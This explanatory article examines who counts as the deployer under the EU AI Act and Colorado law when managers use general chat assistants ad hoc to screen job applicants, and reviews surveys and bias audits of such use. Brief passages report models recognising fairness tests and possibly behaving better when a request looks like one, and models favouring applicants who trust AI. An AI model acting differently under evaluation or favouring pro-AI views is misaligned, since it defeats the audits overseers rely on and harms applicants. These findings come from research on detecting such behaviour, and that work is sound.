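# Who counts as the deployer when general chat assistants are used ad hoc for consequential decisions

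## What is a deployer, and why is a chat assistant a hard case?

In AI law, a deployer is the person or organisation that uses an AI system, as opposed to the company that makes it. The word matters most where AI plays a part in a consequential decision, meaning one about someone's access to work, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care or public benefits, or about the terms they get. The European Union's AI Act and Colorado's new law on automated decisions both put many of their duties on the deployer. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring tools, puts duties on the employer that uses them.

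This arrangement suits a company that buys CV-screening software from a vendor, but it suits a general assistant much less well. A general assistant is a chat system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that its maker offers for many tasks rather than for one kind of decision. Anyone with an account can paste in a file and ask whom to hire. This is ad hoc use, in which someone consults the assistant about a particular decision without procurement, a configured tool or a formal process. It is unclear who the deployer is in such a case, or whether there is one.

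### Two parties, two sets of duties

The division of duties between developers and deployers goes back at least to a White Paper on AI that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in February 2020. The Commission argued that each duty should fall on whoever is "best placed to address any potential risks". Developers can deal with risks that arise while they build a system, but they have less control once someone else is using it, so the Commission wanted the deployer to carry the duty at that stage. It treated liability, or who pays when someone suffers harm, as a separate matter. The White Paper already proposed to count AI in recruitment as high-risk in every case.

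The Act's preamble retains the same reasoning. According to *Recital 93*, deployers know the context of use and the people a system is likely to affect, so they can spot risks that nobody foresaw during development.

The Act attaches its heaviest duties to high-risk AI systems and divides them between the provider (the Act's word for the maker) and the deployer. Under Article 16, in the consolidated text that Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, the provider must meet the technical requirements, run a quality management system, keep documentation, put the system through a conformity assessment before it reaches the market, and register it. The deployer's duties, listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, mostly concern conduct. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs,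 keep its logs for at least six months, and inform people when it helps make decisions about them. For uses such as hiring, these deployer duties apply from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

Colorado law divides the duties in much the same way, though it calls the maker a "developer". Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the developer must tell the deployer what the technology is for, which uses are known to be harmful, what kinds of data it was trained on, and how to monitor it. The deployer must give the affected person notice beforehand, explain an adverse outcome within thirty days, offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable, and keep records for three years. Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026 and that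 it takes effect on 1 January 2027, replacing the earlier Colorado AI Act.

In both systems the two lists interlock. Much of what a deployer has to do depends on something the maker has already handed over.

### From "user" to "deployer"

The 2020 White Paper defined "deployer" as "the person who uses an AI-equipped product or service". When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it wrote "user" instead. Parliament restored "deployer" in its amendments of 14 June 2023 and left the rest of the definition almost unchanged. Under that definition, a deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a "personal non-professional activity". The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had kept "user" and defined it as the person or body "under whose authority the system is used". The final Act uses Parliament's version.

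Accounts differ on why Parliament replaced "user" with "deployer". Yesiltuna (2026), who traced the term through the legislative record, found the argument that "deployer" was the AI community's word and that "user" would clash with other laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Yesiltuna considers this accurate but incomplete, because the GDPR does not define "user" and its articles never mention one. Product-safety law, which uses the terms "end users" and "professional users", is a likelier source of confusion. Wolters Kluwer's 2023 analysis, *Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, offers the simpler explanation that people do not normally think of a product's user as responsible for its compliance.

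That explanation fits how the duties were changing at the time. According to Wolters Kluwer, the 2021 proposal required little of users beyond following the instructions, monitoring the system and keeping logs. Parliament wanted to add trained human oversight, consultation with workers' representatives and an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. The deployers in that analysis are employers, banks and supermarkets.

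The definition does not require a roll-out, although in ordinary English "deploying" suggests that somebody installs a system and sets it to work. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a paper about AI companies that use their own systems, finds no restriction in the definition or the related recital on the type of "use" that makes someone a deployer. The other language versions do not settle the matter, because their wording differs and all 24 versions are equally authentic in law. Yesiltuna notes that the Croatian text has a phrase meaning "the subject that introduces the system", which suggests a roll-out, while the Dutch term is modelled on the one for a data controller and emphasises responsibility for use.

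Koivisto, Koulu and Larsson (2024) argued in *User accounts* that a technical concept loses its familiar context when legislators move it into law, which may make later interpretation unpredictable. They also noted that citizens are mostly missing from the vocabulary of users and deployers. Parliament proposed defining "affected person", but the final list of definitions, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, does not include it.

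### A manager with twelve CVs

For example, a manager at a 40-person firm has twelve CVs for one vacancy. The manager pastes them all into a free general assistant using a personal account, asks for the best three, and interviews only those, which eliminates the other nine applicants. Nobody at the firm has authorised this, so the use is unapproved as well as ad hoc.

The provider and deployer model assumes that the system has a known purpose, that somebody decided to adopt it, and that an organisation is ready to carry out the duties. All three assumptions are harder to rely on when people use a general chat assistant ad hoc for consequential decisions.

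**A known purpose.** Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. For a hiring product, those documents are substantial. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) contains a compliance checklist for recruitment tools built on large language models, the technology behind chat assistants. Under the checklist, the provider has to describe the interface the deployer will see, the system's limitations, the underlying model and its configuration, and the assumptions made about the context of use. The checklist also suggests showing the prompts.

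The manager has none of this. A general assistant is designed for many purposes, and here only the manager's own prompt mentions hiring. That makes some of the deployer's duties hard to state. A deployer must follow the instructions for use and, where it controls the input data, check that the data are relevant to the intended purpose. If the provider wrote no instructions for ranking applicants, it is unclear what following them would involve. Under Colorado law, developers owe deployers documentation only for technology that was marketed, configured, sold, licensed or the like to influence such decisions.

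The Commission is aware of the difficulty. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidance from May, describes intended purpose as fundamental to whether a system is high-risk. It also reports that the draft addresses general-purpose systems whose high-risk uses have not been clearly excluded.

*Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for companies, says they are deployers if they "purchase or license" AI software and use it in the business without modifying it or selling it under their own name. This is a sensible rule of thumb, and several duties in the AI Act seem to presuppose a decision to adopt a system. An employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Public bodies and some private ones must assess a high-risk system's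 impact on fundamental rights "prior to deploying" it, and must describe the period and frequency of the intended use in that assessment.

The manager's use has no contract or start date. It takes a few minutes and may happen only once. Even a firm that wanted to comply would not be prompted to, because its compliance staff do not know about the use. Still, the assumption that a deployer starts by buying or licensing a system is weaker than the guide makes it sound. Advisers picture it that way, but the Act's definition mentions neither buying nor licensing.

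A deployer's duties require an organisation able to carry them out. The people who oversee a high-risk system need competence, training and authority, and Recital 91 adds an adequate level of AI literacy. After a serious incident, the deployer must inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In Colorado, a human reviewer must be trained for the review, look at the relevant primary evidence, have enough information to understand the limitations of the system's output, and not default to that output.

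A bank can organise all this. In the example, the person best able to oversee the assistant is also the one who asked it for the answer. The duty to keep logs covers only logs under the deployer's control, and here the conversation is in a personal account that the firm cannot open. The trouble is that the firm, as an organisation, has no part in what the manager is doing. I don't think its size is the obstacle, since forty people would be enough to appoint and train a reviewer for a screening product.

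The reason for having deployer duties is the one part of the model that still fully applies. The manager knows the vacancy, has the twelve CVs and decides who gets an interview, while the assistant's maker knows none of this. By the logic of *Recital 93*, the manager is best placed to notice that something has gone wrong, even though most of the means of acting on it are missing.

### Four variants

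Small changes to the example put pressure on different parts of the model.

- The firm pays for the assistant, and the manager uses a company account. Now there is a purchase, and the firm may be able to retrieve the conversation. But the firm bought a general assistant, and perhaps nobody there had hiring in mind.
- A private landlord with one flat to let pastes in several tenants' applications and asks which to accept. The decision matters a great deal to the applicants, and there is no organisation behind it.
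- A public official pastes in a benefit claim and asks whether the claimant qualifies. An organisation certainly exists here, and under the AI Act public authorities have extra duties when they use high-risk systems, including registration.
- A job-seeker pastes in her own CV and a job advertisement and asks about her prospects. The assistant may produce much the same assessment as it would for the manager, but she is not deciding anything about anyone else.

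The landlord and the job-seeker both raise the question of whether the exception for personal, non-professional activity applies. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) lists this exception among the boundaries that need close attention. The job-seeker seems to fit it easily, but others may fall outside it sooner than they expect. *Responsible AI in Business* warns that even volunteering for an association can be enough.

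### Three questions to keep apart

Whether a law reaches any of these people depends on three things, which are easy to run together.

In the EU, whether the tool is covered depends on whether the assistant is a high-risk AI system. Colorado's term for a covered tool is "covered ADMT" (automated decision-making technology), and New York City's is "automated employment decision tool".

In the example, the duties could fall on the manager, the firm or the company that makes the assistant, and the answer may differ from one law to another.

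Colorado's threshold for the output's role in a decision is material influence, which means the output has to be more than a trivial factor and has to affect the outcome. The output plays a large role if the manager interviews only the assistant's three picks, but almost none if the manager ranks all twelve CVs first and then asks the assistant to check the spelling of the rejection letters.

The laws connect these questions differently. Under the AI Act, someone can be the deployer of a system that is not high-risk, in which case the Article 26 duties do not apply and the remaining duties are much lighter. In Colorado, a deployer is someone who deploys a covered ADMT, and a technology is covered only if someone uses it to materially influence a consequential decision, so the weight the manager gives the answer helps determine whether the tool is covered.

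## How common is this use, and what can go wrong?

It is probably common for managers to ask a general assistant whom to hire, promote or dismiss, but nobody has a reliable count of how many do. The most relevant surveys are polls by companies that sell CV help to job-seekers, and the studies with better samples measure something broader.

### What managers tell pollsters

The most widely reported figures come from a 2025 poll by Resume Builder, a CV-writing site, titled *Half of Managers Use AI to Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*. The poll covered 1,342 full-time managers, according to *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer. About 65% of the managers said they used AI at work, and 94% of those used it for decisions about the people who report to them, or roughly six in ten managers overall. Within that group, 78%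 used it to decide raises, 77% promotions, 66% layoffs and 64% dismissals. About one in five often let AI make the final decision without human input.

The poll's title overstates these numbers. If 64% of those six in ten managers use AI for dismissals, that is about 39% of all managers, not half. "Use" could also mean anything from asking for help wording a dismissal letter to asking whom to dismiss, and Proskauer notes that most respondents described AI as an aid to their decisions.

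The poll is more useful for showing which tools managers choose. Of the managers who use AI, 53% said they relied most on ChatGPT, 29% on Microsoft's Copilot and 16% on Google's Gemini. So when managers use AI for these decisions, they seem to use a general assistant more often than a specialised product.

Two polls from 2026 are weaker evidence of how common this use is than their headlines suggest. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* surveyed 1,000 US human resources employees in March and reported that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions. It asked about the organisation's use of AI in general, so the figure includes purpose-built screening software as well as chat assistants. ResumeTemplates' *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* surveyed 1,000 US managers in July, all at companies with more than 500 employees. It included only managers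 who already used AI for decisions about their staff, so the "3 in 5" figure doesn't show how common the practice is among managers generally.

There seems to be no independent survey on the same question. The nearest is NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. Between November 2025 and January 2026, researchers at three central banks and an Australian university asked nearly 6,000 chief executives and senior finance managers identical questions. 69% of firms reported using AI, from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States, and the most commonly cited use was text generation with large language models. Most managers in these countries therefore work at firms that use such tools, but the survey did not measure how many managers consult the tools about people.

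There is even less evidence on unapproved use. Proskauer reads the Resume Builder poll as a sign that managers may be using AI more than their employers realise, and Resume Builder reports that two-thirds of the managers who use AI to manage staff have had no formal training. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) adds that workplace policies on generative AI are still rare. None of this measures whether employers allowed the use, because an untrained manager may have the employer's approval and a firm without a policy has neither allowed nor forbidden it.

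### What chat logs can and cannot show

The companies that run the assistants have far more data than any pollster, and they have published some of it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*, one large study sorted eight in ten work-related ChatGPT messages into two groups: obtaining or interpreting information, and making decisions or solving problems. The study, *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, concludes that the assistant provides much of its economic value through decision support. But "making decisions" is a broad label that covers questions about suppliers as well as applicants.

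In *Work at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study, Chin and Richmond (2026) come a little closer to measuring this use. They matched a random sample of more than 800,000 work-related messages from US users to a standard list of work activities, then checked whether each activity traditionally belonged to the sender's occupation. About 61.5% of the messages were for generic tasks, such as writing emails. Of the rest, 43.5% concerned tasks from another occupation. In small workspaces, people with typical levels of use did slightly more of other occupations' tasks, which is consistent with a manager at a 40-person firm doing the work of an HR department.

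Chin and Richmond's study is only a loose fit, though. Managers are not one of its eight occupation groups, and none of the five recurring borrowed tasks it lists comes from human resources. Chin and Richmond also needed a ChatGPT Business account to identify each person's occupation, so a manager using a free personal account at a firm with no such subscription would not appear in the sample.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) suggests that this use is less common. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users of its assistant, Claude, to their usage. People in management occupations made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers mostly use Claude for other things, and notes that many respondents named judgment and management as abilities AI lacks. This is hard to reconcile with a poll in which 94%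 of AI-using managers consult it about their staff, unless they do so rarely. A manager who uses the assistant every day for emails and once a year for pay reviews would be included in the 94%, even though pay reviews would be a tiny share of their sessions.

Anthropic also classifies conversations by what they produce, such as documents, explanations or guidance, and a ranking of twelve CVs could plausibly fall under several of these categories. A more basic problem is that even a perfect label would describe only the conversation. The log ends before the manager sends any invitations, so it can't show whether the manager followed the ranking, had already decided, or was testing the assistant on old applications. It also doesn't show whether the employer knew.

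### Judges and officials

Courts and public bodies leave better records, because they have to give reasons or answer to a regulator. In the best-known case, from January 2023, Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, had to decide whether an autistic child's health insurer should waive the fees for the child's treatment. He asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether autistic minors are exempt from paying for their therapies, and copied the answers into his judgment, which favoured the child.

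Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in ruling T-323 of 2024. It found no breach of due process, because the judge had grounded his decision in law before he used ChatGPT, so the tool had not replaced him. The Court held that judges may not let such a tool do their reasoning for them, and that they must disclose its use and check its output. It also ordered the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines. The due process finding depended on whether the judge's reasoning came before the chatbot's answers, which outsiders usually cannot establish. A manager's shortlist, for example, normally lacks the kind of record that Padilla's judgment provided, which included both his own reasons and the chatbot's answers.

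In March 2023, Justice Anoop Chitkara of the Punjab and Haryana High Court in India asked ChatGPT how courts treat bail when the attackers acted with cruelty. He was hearing a bail case about a fatal assault. He refused bail and wrote in his order that the ChatGPT passage expressed no opinion on the merits and only gave a broader picture of the case law.

A case from Victoria, Australia, is more worrying and closer to unapproved use. In September 2024, the state's Information Commissioner reported that a child protection worker had used ChatGPT to help draft a court report about a child at risk. The court report presented a doll that the father had used for sexual purposes as a sign that the parents provided age-appropriate toys. The Commissioner concluded that this understated the risk to the child, although the error did not change the outcome. Nearly 900 employees of the worker's department,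 almost 13% of its workforce, had opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. The Commissioner ordered the department to block such tools.

These cases are weak evidence of how common this use is. Two of them are public because the judges disclosed what they had done, and the third because somebody noticed odd language in a court document.

### Testing an assistant with paired CVs

If a manager asks an assistant to choose between applicants, the obvious worry is discrimination. Researchers test for it with a method economists developed for human employers. They submit two CVs for the same job, identical except for the name, and record who gets through. For example, one name might be one that readers associate with White applicants, and the other one they associate with Black applicants.

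Suppose a researcher runs 100 such pairs through an assistant and asks each time whether to invite the applicant to a phone interview.

| Result for the pair | Number of pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Both invited | 60 |
| Only the White-named applicant invited | 7 |
| Only the Black-named applicant invited | 3 |
| Neither invited | 30 |

The White-named applicants have an invitation rate of 67% and the Black-named applicants 63%. The 4-point gap comes entirely from ten pairs with a split result, seven favouring the White-named applicant and three the Black-named one. In the other ninety pairs, both applicants got the same result. Ten split pairs are too few to rule out chance. The usual check, McNemar's test, takes the difference between the two split counts, subtracts one, squares the result and divides by the number of split pairs. This gives (4 − 1)² / 10 = 0.9, well below the 3.84 needed for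 significance at the 5% level. With 10,000 pairs and the same proportions, the split counts would be 700 and 300 and the statistic about 159. A manager who swaps names on a few CVs will learn almost nothing about a gap of this size.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used this method to test fourteen models, each on 24,024 pairs of applicants built around real US job postings. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, invited only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. It therefore invited White-named applicants 2.12 percentage points more often, a somewhat larger gap than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large US companies.

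The models released from 2024 onwards instead had either no detectable racial gap or one that favoured Black-named applicants. The largest such gap was 3.01 points, in a small model from Meta. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suspect that training models to behave acceptably first overcorrected the old bias and then moved them closer to neutral. That fits their data, but they did not test the training itself.

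Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five more recent models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and medical triage, asking for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings of four people. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. For rankings of job applicants, they could also rule out a penalty for Black-named applicants as large as the biggest ranking penalty in the earlier study they were checking. They could not rule out a penalty that large for rankings in lending or triage.

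Older results look much worse. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study by Wilson and Caliskan in which models favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases. That study tested a different sort of system, which turns CVs and job descriptions into numbers and ranks them by similarity. Its findings are relevant to some screening software but are a poor guide to how a chat assistant will answer.

On average, recent assistants do not seem to penalise Black-sounding names in these tests. This is an improvement, but a narrow one, because a name is a weak signal. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with more than 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed the answers in only partly overlapping ways. Both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. The same paper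 cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone. It also cites evidence that the wording of a CV can reveal someone's group after the name is gone, so a manager who deletes the names may not have made the CVs anonymous.

Models may also behave better when a request looks like a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models identical applications under different names and later asked what the request had been for, the models identified a fairness or bias test about 89% of the time. The models also called every such comparison a tie, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence of hidden prejudice. The ranking results above come from a disguised version, in which the applications varied in quality.

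### Other ways to get a bad answer

Group averages can hide a lot of instability. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models with downloadable weights on 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India. To know which CVs were stronger, they removed required qualifications from a suitable CV or added desirable ones. They then varied the order of the CVs.

In Roy and colleagues' tests with two CVs, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second. One model did so 58% more often and another 45% more often, and both chose the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first. With four CVs, the strongest was most likely to be picked if it came last. Vohra and Ravikiran found a much smaller effect in the opposite direction, with applicants listed first gaining about a tenth of a place in a ranking of four. This was at least comparable to the largest difference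 by race or gender in the same rankings. The models they tested included those behind the popular chat assistants, so Roy and colleagues' larger figures may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude. Because the two studies found opposite effects, a manager can't correct for the problem by distrusting whichever applicant comes first, or last.

The form of the question also affects the assessment. In Roy and colleagues' tests, scores out of 100 reflected differences in qualifications better than a plain "shortlist" or "reject". For a software engineering job, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, yet it recommended shortlisting the applicant every time. But the score at which a model switched from rejecting to shortlisting ranged from about 53 to 73, depending on the model. When the researchers asked the models to check each qualification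 separately, the rate at which they spotted missing ones ranged from 26% to 87%.

Rewording the prompt seems to be less of a problem than one might expect, at least when the instructions are careful. Vohra and Ravikiran tried two paraphrases of their hiring prompts and found no change in the differences between groups. However, their prompts were short and neutral, so the tests do not cover the kind of prompt a manager might write, such as "we need someone energetic who'll fit in".

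In Roy and colleagues' main Indian test, which compared surnames from disadvantaged castes and tribes with others, names also made no significant difference on average. Individual scores still differed sharply. One model gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78 for the same weakened CV, after giving both 85 for the full version. The researchers picked out such examples afterwards and found some in each direction, so they are not evidence of a pattern. But they are a reason not to treat one score from one conversation as a measurement, because errors that cancel out across many people still affect individual applicants.

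Models can also favour job applicants for irrelevant reasons other than race or gender. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), models that screened CVs favoured applicants who expressed trust in AI over equally qualified applicants who did not. *BiasLab* found that models asked about AI-assisted hiring uniformly favoured it. A manager should therefore give little weight to an assistant's advice on whether to use it for hiring.

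A manager may also ask only for summaries and make the choice alone, but the wording of the summaries can still differ. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) gives examples, which are extreme cases chosen as illustrations. In a pair of GPT-4o-mini summaries for a senior scientist post, written under names associated with different groups, one credited the applicant with "project management, and system implementation", while the other mentioned "user consultation" and the "communicative aspects" of the role. On a scale of how much initiative the text conveys, they scored 0.97 and 0.06 respectively. A manager who reads only the summaries would have no way of noticing such a case.

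### Do people follow the advice?

All this matters less if managers treat the assistant's answer as one opinion among several. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested that with 528 people in the United States. Participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable. Participants who avoided the unsuitable applicant therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

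Each participant did this four times, first without AI and then with recommendations the researchers had made up. Some recommendations were even-handed, some moderately favoured one group at rates taken mostly from tests of real ranking models, and some recommended everyone from one group and no one from the other. The results for high-status jobs were as follows.

| AI recommendations | Share favouring White applicants | Chance that participants chose mostly White applicants |
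| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-White | 74% | 75% |
| Entirely pro-White | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Entirely against White applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants almost exactly reproduced the moderate bias and resisted the extreme bias only a little. The pattern was similar for low-status jobs. Three of the comparisons between biased advice and no advice or even-handed advice were not statistically significant, two for low-status jobs and one for high-status jobs. Scepticism protected participants only partly, since those who rated the recommendations as poor still shifted a long way towards non-White applicants when the advice entirely favoured those applicants.

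This result may not apply directly to the manager with twelve CVs. The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, and many had little or no hiring experience. They were also choosing between applicants of nearly equal merit, so following a biased recommendation meant giving up little or nothing in quality. Wilson and colleagues had to discard about 15% of the trials because participants had chosen the unsuitable applicant, which suggests that some were hardly reading. Most importantly, the bias in the study's recommendations was much larger than the gaps of 0 to 3 points that Gao and colleagues measured in chat models. People who copy an assistant with a small racial bias will make decisions with a similarly small bias. The result is more troubling alongside the order effects, because people who copy an arbitrary ranking make arbitrary decisions.

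Managers may not learn to distrust a bad adviser unless they find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this kind of learning in four experiments. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chat assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. That answer was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference the researchers did not treat as meaningful.

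The finding about feedback carries over fairly well to hiring, although real assistants are not normally instructed to argue for wrong answers and the study used puzzles that people found hard. The manager meets the three applicants the assistant picked and can judge whether they are good. The nine rejected applicants never come in, so the manager will not discover that the best of them was passed over because of their place in the list. Jones and colleagues also found that a conversation persuaded people much more than a bare recommendation of the kind Wilson and colleagues used, and that people followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% of the time versus 65%).

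### When AI advice improves the decision

Managers who decide without an assistant are not a neutral standard of comparison. In the field experiment that Gao and colleagues used as their benchmark, human recruiters favoured White-named applicants by 1.6 points, a worse result than that of most recent models. In Wilson and colleagues' study, people without AI chose evenly between the groups, but they knew researchers were watching. An employer whose managers discriminate might well get fairer shortlists by following a recent assistant.

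Comparisons of human and automated selection on real recruitment data have had mixed results. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters' manual searches of a CV database, automatic matching, and a combination of the two on one platform. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the purely automatic ones, and more deliberation made them fairer still. But deferring to a tool can be the right policy if the tool is good. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Cowgill in which a machine-learning CV screener chose better than human reviewers and gave more interviews to unconventional applicants. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes research across 15 service-sector firms in which managers who overrode job test results more often tended to make worse hires.

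Two experiments with real vacancies by Aka and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence that AI information helps recruiters. In one, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an interview with an AI system. The researchers randomly chose whether the recruiter saw the AI's report or only the CV and a keyword-based score. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone shortlisted, without knowing which group they came from. Applicants shortlisted with the help of the report passed 46% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. The other experiment included the AI interview in the application process for a junior engineering job with 34,493 applicants, and found a difference of 20 percentage points.

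These effects are large, but the estimates are imprecise. The standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 1 to 34 points in the first experiment and −3 to 43 in the second, so the second result taken alone could be chance. Two of the four authors work for micro1, the company whose product they tested. Three-quarters of the applicants invited to the AI interview never finished it, and the researchers did not observe how well anyone later performed in the job.

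The experiment also shows that the benefit came from information in the AI interview that the CV did not contain. In the second experiment, about 21% of applicants who completed the interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent expert who reviewed a sample of recordings agreed with 96% of the AI's skill classifications. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* makes a similar distinction about another randomised trial, in which AI conducted interviews by voice and human recruiters made the decisions. The review regards the trial as strong evidence for collecting information in this way, but not for letting AI make the final selection.

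When a manager pastes twelve CVs into a chat assistant, the assistant has only those CVs to work from, with no interview to check whether their claims are true. Micro1's system also assessed every applicant for a role in the same way, whereas the manager may ask for "the best three" for one vacancy and phrase the question differently for the next.

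## Is the person at the keyboard a deployer under the EU AI Act?

When someone at work asks a chat assistant whom to hire, there is almost always a deployer, and it is more likely to be the employer than the person typing. This is less clear when a manager uses a personal account to assess CVs without the firm's knowledge. Who counts as the deployer matters mainly when the system is high-risk, because deployers of other systems have hardly any duties under the Act.

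Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from July 2026, did not change the definition of a deployer in Article 3(4). A deployer is still a person or body that uses an AI system "under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. Recital 13, in the preamble, repeats this definition and adds only that the use may affect people other than the deployer.

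### One person and one question are enough

The definition covers any "natural or legal person", so an individual can be a deployer, as can a company or public body. There is no minimum size, so the 40-person firm and the landlord with one flat are not exempt for being small. The Act also applies to deployers outside the EU if someone uses the system's output in the EU, which would probably include a manager in Boston who draws up a shortlist for the Dublin office.

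The Act does not define "using". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret it broadly to include use at any point after a system's release. These guidelines cover Article 5, which lists the practices the Act bans outright, but they also interpret the general definition of a deployer. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) mention "professional deployers" among the people who may be talking directly to an AI system, so the Commission evidently accepts that someone can deploy a chatbot just by chatting with it.

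Someone who uses an assistant in a way the provider's terms forbid can probably still be its deployer. In one of the Commission's 2025 examples, an employer who uses AI to infer emotions at work breaks the law even though the provider's contract prohibits it. The example concerns a banned practice, and the Commission says only that misuse counts as use for the purposes of Article 5. Still, it would be odd if employers could avoid their duties by breaking their contract with the provider.

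Neither set of guidelines is binding. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the definition means.

### Whose authority?

Whether the person at the keyboard is a deployer depends mostly on the meaning of "under its authority". In 2025 the European Commission explained authority as taking responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used. In its 2026 guidelines, the Commission added responsibility for the outputs and made clear that a deployer does not need technical control as long as it decides what to use the system for and how. OpenAI controls the technology and runs ChatGPT on its own servers, but it is not the only party that can have authority over the system, because the manager's side decides to use it for choosing job applicants.

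Under both sets of guidelines, employees are not deployers when they use a system under their employer's control. If a newspaper's editors use AI to help write articles, the newspaper is the deployer. The same reasoning applies when the firm pays for the assistant and the manager uses a company account. The firm chose to give staff a general tool and let them decide how to use it, even if it did not have hiring in mind when it bought the subscription. The Commission's 2026 wording allows for "decentralised workflows". Likewise, when an official uses an approved assistant to assess a benefit claim, the public authority is the deployer.

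### When nobody approved the use

Neither set of guidelines discusses an employee who uses AI without the employer's knowledge, and the definition supports two answers.

One reading is that the firm is the deployer even if it didn't know the manager was using the assistant. The manager is filling the firm's vacancy as part of the job, using CVs sent to the firm, and the firm rejects nine of the applicants. A company can only act through people. If not knowing were a defence, a firm with no AI policy would be better off than one that bought a screening tool and supervised it properly.

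The other answer is that the manager is the deployer, because the firm never decided to deploy anything. In 2025 the Commission exempted employees only if they act "within the procedures and under the control" of the employer, and in 2026 only if they act "under the instructions and under the control" of the employer. A manager using a personal account is not following any procedure or instruction about AI. The firm might also cite an example in the 2026 guidelines, in which a company that commissions an advertisement is not a deployer if it has no say in whether and how the agency uses AI. But the example is weak support for a firm that never asked about its managers' use of AI, because an agency is a separate business that can carry the duties itself, whereas an employer can tell its managers how to screen applicants.

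It is much harder to argue that there is no deployer at all. If the manager isn't acting under the firm's authority, then the manager decided what to use the assistant for and how. The exception for personal activity doesn't apply, because recruiting for an employer is part of an occupation, whoever owns the account.

Data protection law has dealt with a similar problem for longer. Its nearest equivalent to the deployer is the controller, who decides why and how to process personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, presumes in its *Guidelines 07/2020* on controllers and processors that an organisation is the controller of whatever its employees do with personal data in the course of its activities. An employee who uses the data for their own purposes, such as setting up a business, becomes a controller and takes on the liability,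 but the employer still has a duty to guard against such misuse, for example through training.

On this approach, the firm is fairly clearly the controller for the twelve CVs, because the manager is using them for the firm's purpose, which is to fill its vacancy. That would change if the manager kept the CVs to find staff for a friend's start-up.

The comparison is weakest where the AI Act is unclear. The Board treats the choice of software as a practical detail that a controller can leave to someone else while remaining the controller. Under the AI Act, however, the deployer must have authority over the decision to use the AI system. A firm could therefore be responsible for the data and still argue that it did not deploy the assistant.

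The firm is probably the deployer if it has said nothing about AI or has tolerated its use, since it controls how its managers recruit and benefits from their work. It has a stronger argument that it is not the deployer if it has banned such use and taken real steps to enforce the ban. The definition does not seem to limit each use to one deployer, so a court could hold both the firm and the manager responsible.

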